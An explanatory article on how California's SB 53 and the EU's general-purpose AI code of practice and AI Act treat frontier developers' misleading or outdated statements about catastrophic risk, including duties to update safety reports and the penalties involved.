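California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must publish a transparency report before or when releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

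The same section forbids all frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The prohibition does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

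The section does not expressly require a developer to correct an earlier report. Suppose a developer reports in good faith that its model failed a test of dangerous biological knowledge, then discovers that a weaker fallback model had answered most of the questions. The original statement was probably lawful, but a developer that repeats it after the discovery can no longer claim good faith. The wording leaves open whether keeping the old report online counts as repeating the statement. The rule for safety frameworks is clearer. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

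California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that make prohibited statements. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the prohibition but not to this penalty. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

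The European Union's code of practice comes closer to a duty to correct. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits developers to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, which generally means one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The update must include a version number, the date, and an explanation of what changed and why. The developer in the example would therefore have to revise its report and record the reason.

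The public might not see that revision, because the code requires developers to publish summaries of these reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers must also complete a new risk assessment before they update the report, as a timeline by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin shows. A new assessment makes sense after a major change to a model, but it could delay the correction of a single wrong figure, so a dated warning in the meantime would help.

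In the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), signatories commit to keep ordinary technical documentation up to date. They must also keep earlier versions for ten years after a model's release, so a regulator can check what a developer used to say.

The code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act, which the Commission could enforce against them from August 2, 2026. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the Act still applies to both. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect or misleading information in response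 to a formal request.

SB 53 and the code both apply to developers and mostly concern severe risks. Neither requires anyone to correct the claim that model A writes better code than model B, although general laws against misleading advertising may apply if a company uses that claim to sell A. A university could have duties under these rules if it released a large enough model of its own. An independent academic who tests someone else's model through an API has no duties under either, even if the academic's score turns out to be wrong and a developer has quoted it in a safety report.
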